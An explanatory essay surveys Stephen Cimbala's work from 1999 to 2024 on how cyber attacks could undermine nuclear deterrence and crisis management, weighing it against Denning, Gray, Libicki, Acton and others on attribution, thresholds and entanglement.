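# Stephen Cimbala on cyber war and nuclear deterrence

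## What question was Stephen Cimbala asking about cyber war and nuclear deterrence?

Stephen J. Cimbala is an American political scientist who writes on nuclear weapons, arms control and US national security policy. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin in 1969 and has worked since 1973 at what is now Penn State Brandywine, a campus outside Philadelphia. His staff page, Penn State Brandywine's *Stephen Cimbala*, still listed him as Distinguished Professor of Political Science in August 2026. He told Penn State in an interview marking his fifty years there that he had written at least 30 books.

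Since 1999, Cimbala has repeatedly asked what happens to nuclear deterrence when the states that practise it can also attack each other's computers and networks. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Cyber*, Cimbala (2014) asked more abstractly what follows if the concepts and practices of cyber war overlap with those of nuclear deterrence, and answered that neither "will be able to live in distinct policy universes". Cyber weapons differ from nuclear weapons in almost everything that makes a deterrent threat work, and he warns against easy analogies between them. But nuclear forces run on computers and communications that an opponent can attack, and an attack early in a crisis could leave leaders confused just when they most need to see clearly.

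### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. A state can do this by threatening unacceptable retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or by convincing the opponent that an attack would not achieve its aim (deterrence by denial). Nuclear powers have relied mainly on punishment to deter each other, because nobody has built a defence that could reliably stop a large missile attack. Cimbala accepts that missile defences might add some denial later, though in 2014 he still considered them technically and politically contentious.

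A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attack that would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. If one state could destroy all of its rival's missiles and bombers at once, it would have a reason to try, and the rival, knowing this, would have a reason to fire early rather than lose its weapons. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. If each side knows that the other could still deliver one, neither gains by going first. Some strategists think this requires only a "minimum deterrent", a fairly small force just large enough to guarantee unacceptable retaliation.

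A country needs more than warheads to answer a nuclear attack with a second strike. Radars and satellites have to detect the attack, leaders have to hear of it and believe it, and an order has to reach crews who may be underwater or under attack themselves. Leaders need the same links to hold weapons back. The people, sensors, computers and communications that do this work make up a country's nuclear command and control. Cimbala mostly uses a broader military term, C4ISR, which stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

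How much a government asks of this system depends on when it means to fire. It can launch on warning, sending off its weapons when sensors report an incoming attack and before anything lands. Or it can ride out the attack, absorbing the first strike and retaliating with what survives. Launching on warning saves weapons that the attack would otherwise destroy, but it leaves very little time for checking. Cimbala and Lowther (2024), in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, put the interval between the first sign of a launch and the arrival of the warheads at perhaps a few minutes. (Adam Lowther, his co-author there, is vice president of research at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, where Cimbala is a senior fellow.)

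Cyber attacks endanger both launching on warning and riding out an attack before retaliating. A government that launches on warning depends on accurate sensor data, so corrupted data could make it launch when no attack is under way or fail to launch while missiles approach. A government that rides out the attack has more time to find out what happened, but it then needs communications that still work. Cimbala considers launch on warning more vulnerable because it already leaves so little time and so few options.

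### What he means by cyber war

Cyber war usually means attacks on an opponent's computers, networks and data for military or political ends. Cimbala has never kept strictly to that meaning. In *Nuclear Crisis Management and Information Warfare*, Cimbala (1999) wrote about "information warfare", which he defined as exploiting the content or processing of information to one's advantage, in peace, crisis or war, while keeping opponents from doing the same. He included two terms from the analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt: "cyberwar", an information-based way of fighting battles, and "netwar", its counterpart in conflicts between social groups. He acknowledged that his definition was expansive and permissive.

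Cimbala later dropped these distinctions. In a footnote to *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, Cimbala (2018) acknowledged that he was using "information warfare" and "cyberwar" interchangeably, "although some cyber grammarians might insist" on keeping cyberwar for digital attacks on systems and networks and information warfare for broader kinds of influence. He repeated the note, nearly unchanged, in 2022.

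The wording matters, as Cimbala's own examples show. His 2016 article *Nuclear Deterrence in Cyber-ia* lists six well-known computer attacks from 2007 to 2013. Four hit civilian targets: websites in Estonia and Georgia, American banks, and the oil company Saudi Aramco. The other two hit military ones. Stuxnet, purpose-built malware, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and an attack on Syria's air defences in September 2007 opened the way for an air strike. None of the six touched a nuclear command system. The Syrian case comes nearest to what worries him, since it weakened a state's ability to detect and respond to an attack already on its way. Flooding a bank's website with traffic is little evidence that anyone could corrupt a missile-warning network, but using one word for both makes it easy to infer the second from the first.

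### "Cyber-nuclear separatism"

In the 2014 and 2016 articles, both in the US Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*, Cimbala complained that experts were treating nuclear deterrence and cyber warfare separately, which he called "cyber-nuclear separatism". He found this division of labour understandable, because few people can master both subjects, but thought it hid how a nuclear crisis would now unfold. The American military had connected the two more closely than the scholars had, at least in its formal structure. When he wrote in 2014, US Cyber Command was part of Strategic Command, which was responsible for the country's nuclear forces.

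Cimbala thought cyber war and nuclear deterrence had come to be studied separately partly because cyber weapons attract people who hope for a less nuclear future. In theory, these weapons can disable an enemy's forces with little physical destruction. In the 1990s, many American defence thinkers also expected high-technology conventional war to replace nuclear weapons, so people interested in the future of war studied information and left nuclear weapons to specialists in the past. Cimbala replied that the same governments would keep both kinds of weapons.

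He also thought the separation was becoming more dangerous. During the Cold War, the two superpowers had so many missiles and bombers that plenty would survive even if a great deal went wrong, so fairly simple arrangements for warning and command were good enough. The tools for attacking computers were primitive, and armed forces relied much less on their information systems. Since then, the arsenals have shrunk and the tools have improved. He argued that smaller forces may be good for arms control but leave less margin for error if a cyber attack comes before or alongside a missile attack. In 2022 he added that a government with few weapons might fear losing any of them and so be more inclined to strike first.

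Cimbala gave little evidence for this complaint. He named no separatists in either article and did not survey the literature. The situation he described also did not last. By 2018 his footnotes included Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" and several studies by Andrew Futter, all of which discuss the two subjects together. He did not use the word "separatism" in his 2022 article.

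More recent work shows even less of the old division, so Cimbala's description of a divided field would be hard to defend now, though it may well have been fair in 2014. Schneider (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, starts from the half-century in which nuclear forces became digital. The US Air Force's professional schools now put the question to their students. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability* examines how well nuclear command systems would withstand cyber attack, and whether such an attack could escalate to nuclear conflict. Robert Litwak of George Washington University goes further than Cimbala did in 2014. According to the announcement of his October 2026 talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Strategic Stability during the Cold War and Beyond* (2026), he argues that the incentive to strike first has revived,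 and that a first strike would come in cyberspace and outer space, most likely against nuclear command and control.

### The articles in order

In the 1999 article, published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Cimbala questioned the assumption that nuclear weapons and information warfare came from "entirely separate gene pools". He also set out the account of crisis management that most of the later articles reuse. Crisis management here means that opposing governments try to protect their interests in a confrontation without letting it become a war. He restated the argument in terms of cyberwar in a 2011 *Strategic Studies Quarterly* article subtitled "Phishing for Trouble?". In a 2012 companion article in the same journal, he moved from crises to nuclear deterrence in the information age generally.

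The 2014 article introduced the term "separatism" and added a table contrasting cyber war with nuclear deterrence and a set of force calculations. In 2016 Cimbala added the list of real attacks and cited the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's doubts about whether deterrence works in cyberspace at all. A 2017 article in *Defense & Security Analysis* framed the relationship between cyber war and nuclear deterrence as a question of "coexistence or competition?".

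In 2018, when Cimbala was writing for the journal of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, reviewers pressed him on why leaders who want to end a crisis without war would authorise cyber attacks during it. He accepted the logic of the objection, but answered that such attacks could also serve as bargaining, a way to get better terms or a better position if war came anyway. *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022), published in the *Naval War College Review*, added Cold War and post-Cold War false alarms and some advice for governments.

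Cimbala and Lowther then recast the argument in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, a chapter written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They describe nuclear deterrence as at its core "an information operation", an attempt to shape what an adversary believes about risk. They conclude that the worst thing a cyber attack can do to a command system is deceive it. Destroying it would be less dangerous, because leaders would know they had lost it. In a 2024 article in the journal of NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, they put cyber attack first among eight challenges for the alliance and predicted that Russia would probably attack American warning and command networks before using a nuclear weapon.

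### What changed between 1999 and 2022

Much of the text in the *Naval War College Review* article also appears in the first article. It repeats, almost word for word, the definition of a crisis and the four requirements for managing one. It also reuses quotations from Robert Jervis, Alexander George and Bruce Blair, three established authorities on nuclear strategy and crises. An author's note in 2022 credits the 2011 article for some of the material, but much of the wording dates from 1999.

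Cimbala also kept the same examples. Two are hypothetical. In one, a virus in a communications network alters a message. One side means to signal resolve, but the other reads a willingness to yield, presses on and meets unexpected resistance. In the other, the crew of an American missile submarine comes under attack, loses touch with Washington and decides to launch. The real cases are the mobilisation timetables of July 1914 and the American U-2 spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Neither involved a computer attack. They are good evidence that governments in a crisis act on bad information and short deadlines, but they cannot show whether hackers could make this worse.

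By 2022, Cimbala had dropped some of his 1999 material. In 1999 he still felt he had to explain why nuclear weapons mattered after the Cold War, and he gave four reasons. He also quoted V. I. Tsymbal, a Russian speaker who told a 1995 conference in Moscow that Russia reserved the right to answer information warfare with nuclear weapons. It is a pity that this passage is missing in 2022, since it shows most directly how a cyber attack could lead to nuclear war. More recently, *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* (Hu, 2025), an article by a US Army lieutenant, begins from the same worry, that a capable state will decide a cyber attack deserves a nuclear response.

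The most important addition since 1999 is "left-of-launch" attack, the use of cyber weapons to disable missiles before or during launch. The United States had apparently used it against North Korea. In 2018 and again in 2022, Cimbala asked whether a government attacked this way in a nuclear crisis would back down or fire its remaining missiles. Unlike the older examples, this one involves a direct cyber attack on a nuclear-armed state's missiles. The 2022 article also added two scares that, again, involved no hacking. In November 1983, Soviet intelligence reacted with alarm to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in nuclear release procedures. In January 1995, Russian early warning detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase.

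Cimbala discusses artificial intelligence only briefly. In 2022 he warned that governments might hand warning, attack assessment and even response to AI because they believe machines are faster and more accurate, and then defer to them. In 2024 he and Lowther mentioned AI only in connection with drones.

Cimbala has become more certain that cyber war will affect nuclear crises. In 1999 he wrote that the assumption that nuclear weapons and information warfare belong to separate gene pools "may be incorrect for some kinds of situations", and he allowed that the two might develop side by side without ever meeting. By 2014 he had ruled that out, writing in the chapter with Lowther that cyber warfare "is certain to disrupt successful crisis management". Better cyber weapons and more digital command systems justify part of that change, but the historical record does not justify the word "certain".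 In 2022 he acknowledged that almost all of the world's experience of managing nuclear crises came before the information age.

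## Does the theory of nuclear deterrence carry over to cyberspace?

Cimbala thinks nuclear deterrence theory does not carry over to cyberspace, at least not directly. A state considering a nuclear attack can foresee that the victim would notice, know whom to blame and be able to retaliate with damage that outweighs any gain. Both sides also know in advance which act would trigger that retaliation. Neither a state considering a cyber attack nor its potential victim can be nearly as sure of these things.

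Cimbala set out the differences in a table in 2014. He reprinted it in 2016 with one addition, and later shortened it for the chapter with Lowther. Its six rows amount to this:

| | Cyber war | Nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | Often unclear, and a third party can pose as someone else | Almost certainly clear if the attacker is a state |
| Damage | Mostly to networks and data, with possible effects on armed forces, the economy and society | Catastrophic, even in a "limited" nuclear war |
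| Denial or punishment | Strong defences or quick repairs can defeat an attack | A threat to retaliate is more credible than a promise to defend |
| Aim | Usually disruption or confusion | Rests on the threat of massive, prompt destruction |
| Visibility | Victims may not notice an attack for a long time, or may not report it | The first hostile use since 1945 would change world politics, whatever its size |
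| Cost of entry | Low enough for individual hackers | High: a state must supply infrastructure, expertise and long-term money |

One column of the table describes a kind of attack and the other a way of preventing attacks, so the table alone cannot show that deterrence fails in cyberspace. Showing that would require working out how each difference would affect a deterrent threat.

### Finding the culprit

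To retaliate, a government has to know who attacked it. Establishing this, which is called attribution, was seldom a worry with nuclear weapons, because few states have them and the sensors that detect a missile also give some idea of where it came from. Cimbala and Lowther think even terrorists' nuclear materials can be traced.

Cyber attackers can hide much better than nuclear attackers. In *Nuclear Crisis Management and “Cyberwar”*, Cimbala (2011) pointed out that they can work from inside the victim's country or send an attack through the computers of people who know nothing about it. An attacker who expects to stay unknown has little reason to fear punishment. The defender may also punish the wrong state, which would not deter the real attacker and could start a war.

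A third party might want to provoke a war between two rivals, which is known as a "catalytic" war. Cimbala imagined Serbian or Baltic hackers joining a clash between Russia and Georgia, and Japanese or Chinese hackers joining a war between the two Koreas. In 2016 he added that an outsider might fake an American or Russian message. In the extreme case, he thought, a hacker could trigger a false attack warning or a fake launch order.

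Cimbala's most useful example starts from Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Suspicion fell on Israel, the United States or both. According to Cimbala, one of the first experts to analyse the code thought it might have set the Iranian programme back by two years, making it "nearly as effective as a military strike" without killing anyone. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the attack came in peacetime. Cimbala asked readers to suppose instead that unknown parties tried something similar against a nuclear-armed Iran during a crisis with Israel.

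He left the scenario there, but it can be taken further. Iran's leaders would see equipment failing at a nuclear site just when they most feared an Israeli strike. They would suspect Israel, and would have to judge whether the sabotage was the whole attack or the start of a larger one against their weapons. Israel would have no way to prove its innocence. A third party that wanted a war would only need to stay hidden until the crisis was over.

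The main problem is time. Cimbala (2012) warned in *Chasing Its Tail* that the victim of a cyberattack might be unable to identify the attacker before having to decide whether to retaliate. Governments can also obscure their role in an attack. During Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, hackers attacked some 38 Georgian and Western websites, apparently timed to match the Russian army's operations, but Cimbala noted that sympathetic criminal groups might have acted without the Russian government's direct involvement. By 2022 he saw extensive evidence that Russia, China and others used civilian hackers to serve national goals, and he also worried about hacktivists who join a conflict without any state's permission.

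Attribution is easier than the table implies when investigators have time. Denning (2015), in *Rethinking the Cyber Domain and Deterrence*, recalled that police identified and arrested 19 people who had flooded the websites of PayPal, Mastercard and Visa using the Low Orbit Ion Cannon, a tool that did nothing to hide its users. Nacita and Reith (2018), in *Cyber War and Deterrence*, cite a report by the security firm Mandiant that exposed hacking by China's army. International agreements followed, and observers then counted fewer intrusions. *Back to Reality* (2018) examines two cases in which the United States retaliated for Russian and Chinese operations by means other than cyber attacks, which required it to identify who was responsible.

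These cases weaken Cimbala's first row as a general statement about cyberspace, but they are much less relevant to a nuclear crisis, because police and security firms can wait for an investigation to finish and a president who has just received a missile warning cannot. A crisis will also nearly always have an obvious suspect, so the greater danger is that leaders will wrongly blame that suspect, rather than that they will have nobody to blame.

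### Damage that frightens less

Even if the defender knows who attacked, it still has to threaten something terrible enough to matter. The rows on damage and aims both bear on this. Most cyber attacks disrupt or confuse, and victims usually recover. Denning observes that if an attacker shuts down a generator by altering data in its control system, engineers may be able to restart it by restoring the data, whereas they would have to rebuild a bombed generator. Nacita and Reith judge that a 75-year-old woman outdid the Russians when, a year after the attacks on Georgia, she cut a cable with a shovel and took the whole of Armenia offline.

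A government also cannot predict with much confidence what its own cyber weapons would do. Cimbala explains that they work only if the target has flaws its defenders have missed, and that the harm depends on how long repairs take, which neither side knows in advance. Proving that it has such a weapon is difficult too. A nuclear test shows that a bomb works without making the next one less dangerous, but showing an opponent a cyber weapon reveals which flaw to repair. Nacita and Reith mention a proposal to leak American cyber capabilities on the ground that a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. That is true, but a leaked weapon may deter an opponent only until it repairs the flaw.

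In 2016 Cimbala added Stuxnet to the table as the exception on damage, calling it "an exceptional, purpose-built destroyer" of the nuclear facilities it targeted. Cimbala and Lowther dropped the name and wrote only that "physical effects are possible". Stuxnet does little to support the case for deterrence by punishment. It delayed Iran's programme but, in Nacita and Reith's judgement, did not seem to change the programme's direction. Cimbala remarked on how calmly Tehran reported the episode, and an attack that a government can play down is a poor model for unacceptable retaliation. Stuxnet matters far more as evidence that malware can break equipment at a guarded nuclear site.

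A defender can compensate for the weakness of cyber retaliation by threatening physical force. In July 2011 the Pentagon published its first formal cyber strategy. By Cimbala's account, the Pentagon expected some attacks on American information systems to meet traditional definitions of war, which might justify responding with a cyber attack, physical force or both. Adding physical force makes the threat more frightening, but it also obliges the defender to say which attacks are serious enough to warrant it.

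### No clear line to cross

An escalation threshold is a line that both sides recognise as the start of a more dangerous stage of conflict. The first use of a nuclear weapon is about as clear as a threshold can be, but nothing comparable marks the start of a cyber war. Intruders can stay in a network for months without causing obvious harm, and some victims who find them keep quiet. A threat to retaliate against "an attack" means little if the opponent has been inside the network for a year and neither side has called it an attack.

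Martin Libicki, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, drew up a list of things that had been clear in the Cold War, which Cimbala quotes. Several match the table: governments would have known who attacked and how bad the damage would be, and any hostile nuclear use "crossed an acknowledged threshold". Libicki also included points that the table lacks:

- The thousandth bomb could be as powerful as the first. A cyber attack may stop working once the victim has seen it.
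- Each side could aim at the other's weapons. Code is easy to copy and hard to find.
- Nobody expected private firms to defend themselves. Many of today's likely targets belong to private firms.
- Both sides always had a lot to lose. A lone hacker may have very little.
- No higher level of war existed. A state that is losing an exchange of cyber attacks can still turn to conventional or nuclear weapons.

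Cimbala gives too little attention to the point about higher levels of war. Nuclear retaliation was frightening partly because there was no higher level to escalate to, whereas the other side can answer cyber retaliation with something worse.

The United States tried to extend its nuclear threat to "strategic" attacks by non-nuclear means in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's official statement of nuclear policy. Cimbala (2018), in *The Trump Nuclear Posture Review*, took this to mean that a nuclear reply to such attacks had become more likely. His examples were cyber attacks that killed many Americans or allies, destroyed critical infrastructure on a wide scale, or struck nuclear command and early-warning systems. He added that the policy assumed the attacker could be identified clearly enough, which he called "no small challenge".

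A nuclear threat might help deter a cyberattack that would cause mass deaths or wreck a power grid, because the damage would be visible. An attack on early warning systems is much harder to fit into the policy. Its only sign might be bad data, and the victim would have to work out what had happened using systems it no longer trusted. Malware that an opponent has planted but not yet activated is harder still, because it could be used for either spying or an attack.

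Hu thinks a nuclear response to a cyber attack is unlikely when both sides have nuclear weapons. He reasons that a state planning a cyber attack with serious physical effects must be as careful as one planning to drop bombs, since either could lead to nuclear war. States therefore keep most of their hostile cyber activity below the level of armed conflict. If he is right, ordinary nuclear deterrence already restrains the worst cyber attacks, and no new theory is needed. But the main evidence is that such attacks have not happened between nuclear powers, which might equally be because they are hard to carry out.

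### Defence and the price of an attack

Denial is easier in cyberspace than against nuclear weapons, because good defences stop many cyber attacks and defenders can often repair the damage from the rest. Deterrence by denial might therefore prevent some attacks that the threat of punishment cannot. Denning argues that technology already exists to stop many attacks that rely on forged addresses, and that many others exploit flaws that already have patches. People are slow to use either. She reports that operators of power and water systems hesitate to update old software for fear of interrupting service, and that the American military can take five to ten years to buy new technology.

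A defender may block nearly every cyberattack without deterring anyone. A state whose nuclear first strike failed would face ruin, but a hacker whose intrusion fails can usually try again. Cimbala noted that skilled attackers can sometimes repeat their attempts almost indefinitely, even against agile defenders. Blocking attacks deters further attempts only if failure has consequences for the attacker or success looks hopeless.

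The low cost of entry makes deterrence harder in cyberspace because it increases the number of people a government has to deter, some of whom have no territory or forces to threaten. It also complicates arms control. Cimbala doubted that negotiators could certify that the hackers in their own countries were under control. In 2022 he went much further and wrote that small groups of hacktivists now had the potential "to shake the world".

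Breaking into a missile-warning network costs far more than flooding a website, so the claim that cyberattacks have a low cost of entry is too strong, at least where nuclear weapons are concerned. Denning points out that a sophisticated capability needs considerable investment, and suggests that terrorists still prefer bombs because they are easier. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* accepts that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack nuclear command systems, but stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to one and control it secretly.

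### Is "cyber deterrence" the wrong idea?

Denning argues that much of the difficulty comes from how people pose the problem. Nobody has a theory of "land deterrence" or "sea deterrence", she observes, because governments try to deter particular weapons and acts. Nuclear deterrence concerns one very lethal weapon that few states can build, while "cyber" includes both tools for teenagers and Stuxnet. She proposes two ways to narrow the subject. One is to choose classes of cyber weapon that a government might realistically deter. The other is to apply arrangements that already deter people, such as domestic criminal law and international rules for states.

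Her leading example of a deterrable cyber weapon is a nuclear warhead that an attacker explodes high above the earth to burn out electronics. Nuclear deterrence already covers it, as she says, and engineers can also shield vital equipment. The example is slightly awkward, since the weapon is deterrable because it is nuclear. The case she cites against the hackers who attacked PayPal is better evidence, because the authorities faced a specific act, an identifiable group and a law they could enforce.

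Cimbala reported Denning's advice in 2016 but, in a table in the same passage, treated "cyber war" as one thing. He would have done better to follow the advice. The left-hand column would need separate sets of answers for flooding a website, stealing secrets, sabotaging a power grid and breaking into a missile warning system, because the damage, visibility, cost and prospects for deterrence differ in each case.

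Nacita and Reith, two US Air Force officers, also object to borrowing Cold War language. They found that recommendations from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, resembled a Cold War playbook and even used the term "second strike". In their view, nuclear threats suited a particular political aim and a particular opponent, so planners should first decide whom they want to stop from doing what, and then choose the means. Public exposure might work against one state, and stronger defences against another.

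Colin Gray (2013), who taught strategic studies at the University of Reading, saw less need for new theory. In *Making Strategic Sense of Cyber Power*, he held that the general theory of strategy covers networked computers as it had covered aircraft and nuclear weapons. In his view, planners should ask what political difference an attack would make. He warned against copying tactics from one kind of warfare to another, but thought the underlying logic stayed the same. He expected cyber power to matter mainly as a help to other forces, and found stories of catastrophic stand-alone cyber attacks unpersuasive. His argument is a good corrective to panic, but it is less helpful on attribution, because a government cannot use a general theory of strategy to identify who is in its network.

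In 2016, Cimbala reached a conclusion close to Gray's. He wrote that applying models designed for nuclear deterrence directly to cyberspace would create "paradigm pandemonium", and that cyber tools will not remove the need for nuclear deterrence. He worried less about a "strategic" cyber war fought on its own than about cyber attacks that help or hinder conventional forces and nuclear deterrence. The table supports his warning about models reasonably well. It offers less support for his claim about such attacks, which depends on how much nuclear forces rely on vulnerable computers.

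Other writers would drop cyber deterrence altogether. A piece in The Cipher Brief calls it a "fool's errand" because rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact and always seeking the initiative. Van de Velde (2023), in *Cyber Deterrence Is Dead! Long Live “Integrated Deterrence”!*, objects to treating it as a separate concept. Hu believes that constant cyber conflict now plays the role that proxy wars played in the Cold War, and is safer because fewer people die. The Strategy Bridge's *Re-Envisioning the Cyber Domain for Deterrence*, however, argues that governments can still build deterrence through resilience, the ability to respond and a visible willingness to do so.

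The case for continuous contest is strong for everyday spying and disruption. Like the visibility row in Cimbala's table, it starts from the fact that intrusions go on all the time without anyone treating them as war. Continuous contest becomes dangerous around nuclear command and control. A state that keeps probing its rival's warning network in peacetime may regard this as routine, but the rival cannot reliably tell routine probing from preparation for a first strike.

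## How could cyber attacks upset the handling of a nuclear crisis?

Cimbala thinks opposing governments need four things to get through a confrontation without war: clear communication, time to think, a way for the other side to back down, and an accurate idea of the other side's intentions and forces. He argues that a cyber attack could take away any of them.

### One crisis, four failures

Cimbala suggests a scenario in which Russian troops are fighting in Georgia or Ukraine, a year after that country joined NATO over Russia's objections. Suppose the country is Georgia and neither side wants a nuclear war, but each planted malware in the other's military networks long before the fighting began.

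Cyber attacks first disrupt communication, which each government needs to tell the other how it sees the situation and to stay in touch with its own forces. In one scenario, NATO tells Moscow that it will defend Georgia, but malware alters the message and Moscow reads it as an offer to yield. Russian troops advance and meet resistance their leaders did not expect. The malware also cuts NATO commanders off from their political leaders. Some governments authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under a few strict conditions. A commander under attack may decide that those conditions apply, and leaders who cannot reach him will not know how desperate his position looks.

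Warning systems can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. Both errors become more likely in a crisis, because the other side has stopped following the routine that analysts know. If parts of the radar picture then vanished, officers short of time would be unable to tell whether they were seeing a fault, a hack or the start of a strike, and some might advise acting before they lost the rest. Cimbala expects leaders in this position to panic about losing their military options. He adds that America's Cold War nuclear plan relied on very precise timing, so corrupted data could have sent several weapons to the same target, or some to friendly bases.

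By now both governments are short of the imagination and good information needed to find the other side a dignified way out. Cimbala thinks the victims of a cyber attack would fall back on standard operating procedures. He cites the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that bureaucracies tend to take the first option that is good enough. In the Georgian crisis, the standard procedures are to raise the alert, disperse the forces and prepare to strike, and none of these gives NATO a way to let Russia withdraw without humiliation.

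Finally, each side misreads the other. A government that raises its alert wants to show that it is ready to fight but will not attack first, which is hard to convey even in good conditions. The higher alert may also loosen the rules of engagement without the political leaders realising it. Russian officers with half their sensors working see NATO aircraft flying closer than usual and conclude that a strike is coming.

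Cimbala does not estimate how likely any of these failures is. The altered message is probably the least plausible, because governments also communicate by moving their forces, as Cimbala acknowledged in 2018, and NATO troops digging in would contradict an offer to yield. The later failures are more plausible, because people check less when they have very little time.

### What the real crises show

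Cimbala uses the Cuban missile crisis to show why time and a way to back down matter in a nuclear crisis. President Kennedy publicly promised not to attack Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from allied territory, which let Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdraw his own missiles without complete humiliation. Kennedy and his advisers took several days to see why Khrushchev needed a way to back down. Some advisers argued for an air strike and invasion throughout the thirteen days, and Cimbala thinks Kennedy might well have agreed with less time.

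His example of misperception is the American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace during the same crisis. Both sides sent up fighters. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have taken the aircraft for a bomber, or for a scout ahead of an attack. The Soviets gave the Americans the benefit of the doubt, and American fighters escorted the U-2 back to Alaska. Cimbala and Lowther concede that neither side's control of its nuclear forces was in danger, which made it easier for the Soviets in particular to hold back.

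In November 1983, the Soviet Union responded to NATO's Able Archer exercise by collecting intelligence on an unprecedented scale and flying many more reconnaissance missions. NATO was about to deploy new medium-range missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders already suspected that it might be planning a first strike. An American presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that their fear had probably been real and that American intelligence had taken it too lightly. The alarm over the Norwegian research rocket in January 1995 ended when Moscow received confirmation that nobody was attacking.

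These cases involved misperception rather than hacking, and they ended peacefully because somebody had time to check or was willing to doubt the worst interpretation. The RAND analyst Martin Libicki, whom Cimbala quotes, lists these as conditions for successful crisis management, along with the ability to tolerate a temporary loss. A cyber attack would probably reduce the time available. Its effect on doubt is harder to predict, because an officer who knows that hackers may have tampered with the warning system has a new reason to disbelieve any alarm, true or false.

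Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), two political scientists who discuss Cimbala's work, offer better evidence in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. They recall that the North American air defence command, NORAD, has received false signs of missile launches because of faulty computer parts and loose circuits. Once, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape of a nuclear war into the live system. They reason that an attacker could in principle cause such errors deliberately. But NORAD's staff caught these errors, and an attacker would have to produce one that they did not catch.

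### When one kind of attack looks like another

Leaders may also have to decide what to do when they are unsure whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon. Cimbala lists four possibilities:

- a nuclear attack from an unknown source
- a suspected first use that nobody can prove
- a nuclear "test" meant to intimidate, with no immediate destruction
- a conventional strike that the victim at first mistakes for a nuclear one

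Cimbala quotes George Quester, who has written on the consequences of nuclear first use. Quester points out that large conventional bombs built to destroy underground bunkers produce sounds and ground tremors that a distant observer could mistake for a small nuclear explosion. The victim would also wonder why someone was bombing its command posts, and might conclude that an all-out attack had begun.

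Cimbala's other example is an American plan to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles whose launchers could also carry nuclear-armed missiles. Russia objected during the New START arms control talks in 2010 because its radars could detect the missile but not identify the warhead. This is an example of entanglement, which means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share launchers, sensors or communications. A country may then mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one, or an attack on one kind of force for an attack on both. The bunker-busting bomb involves entanglement only if the bunker also serves nuclear forces.

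James Acton, a nuclear security expert, developed the idea of entanglement in a 2018 article, "Escalation Through Entanglement". Barry Posen had written a book on inadvertent escalation in 1991. The 2022 article does not use the word "entanglement". As Schneider explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Acton argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would want to attack command and communication systems that support conventional operations. Some of these systems also serve nuclear forces, so a side trying only to win a conventional battle could badly damage its opponent's nuclear command. Acton's argument explains the danger of cyber attacks better than Cimbala's two examples, neither of which involves a computer. A hacker who breaks into a shared satellite network to hide an air raid may also prevent officers from detecting nuclear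 missiles.

### Attacking the networks that could end the crisis

Cimbala thought in 2011 that military needs would make it hard for governments to refrain from cyber attacks in a crisis, even if the attacks made the crisis harder to calm. Each side wants to get into the other's networks to learn whether and when it plans to use nuclear weapons and, if possible, to obstruct the launch. But each side also needs to tell the other that it will stand down if the other does, and to know that the message has arrived. A commander in a conventional war wants to blind the enemy, but Cimbala warns that blinding a nuclear-armed opponent may be self-defeating, because the opponent then cannot see that the other side is holding back.

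This dilemma would be less severe if leaders had a separate channel that nobody attacked. Cimbala suggests that the American and Russian cyber commands might have their own encrypted hotline. The hotline would carry the offer to stand down, but the Russian president would still need working sensors to check that American forces were standing down, and working communications to order his own forces to do the same. Cimbala expects all this to be even harder once someone has used a nuclear weapon, when NATO would also have to keep its members united.

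### Why would anyone start?

Reviewers of the 2018 article doubted that leaders who wanted to avoid war would authorise cyber attacks during a crisis. They thought it made more sense to launch such attacks together with a first strike. Cimbala accepted their logic but replied that cyber attacks could also be a form of bargaining, used to get better terms or a better position if war came. His example was "left-of-launch" attacks, which use cyber weapons to disable missiles before or during launch. These could leave missile defences with fewer missiles to stop and make the other side doubt whether its own missiles would work.

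American practice gives the reviewers some support. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a group of essays on new technology and nuclear stability, report that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. In both cases, the cyber capabilities accompanied the use of force. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what Washington would risk against a nuclear-armed country.

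Earlier in the same article, Cimbala mentions a possibility that would have been a better answer. Malware planted long before a crisis might activate unexpectedly, or without its creators fully controlling it. Nobody would then have to decide to launch a cyber attack during the crisis. The decision that matters would come in peacetime, when breaking into a rival's network looks like ordinary spying.

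The bargaining reply also has a practical problem. Secret sabotage gives the opponent no reason to make concessions, and revealing it would prompt the opponent to repair the damage. A reputation for such attacks might still make an opponent doubt its own systems, and North Korea has had reason to worry since the *New York Times* reported in 2017 on an American programme against its missiles. But that doubt could lead a government to fire early as easily as to give way, and Cimbala does not say which he expects.

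### The attack that nobody notices

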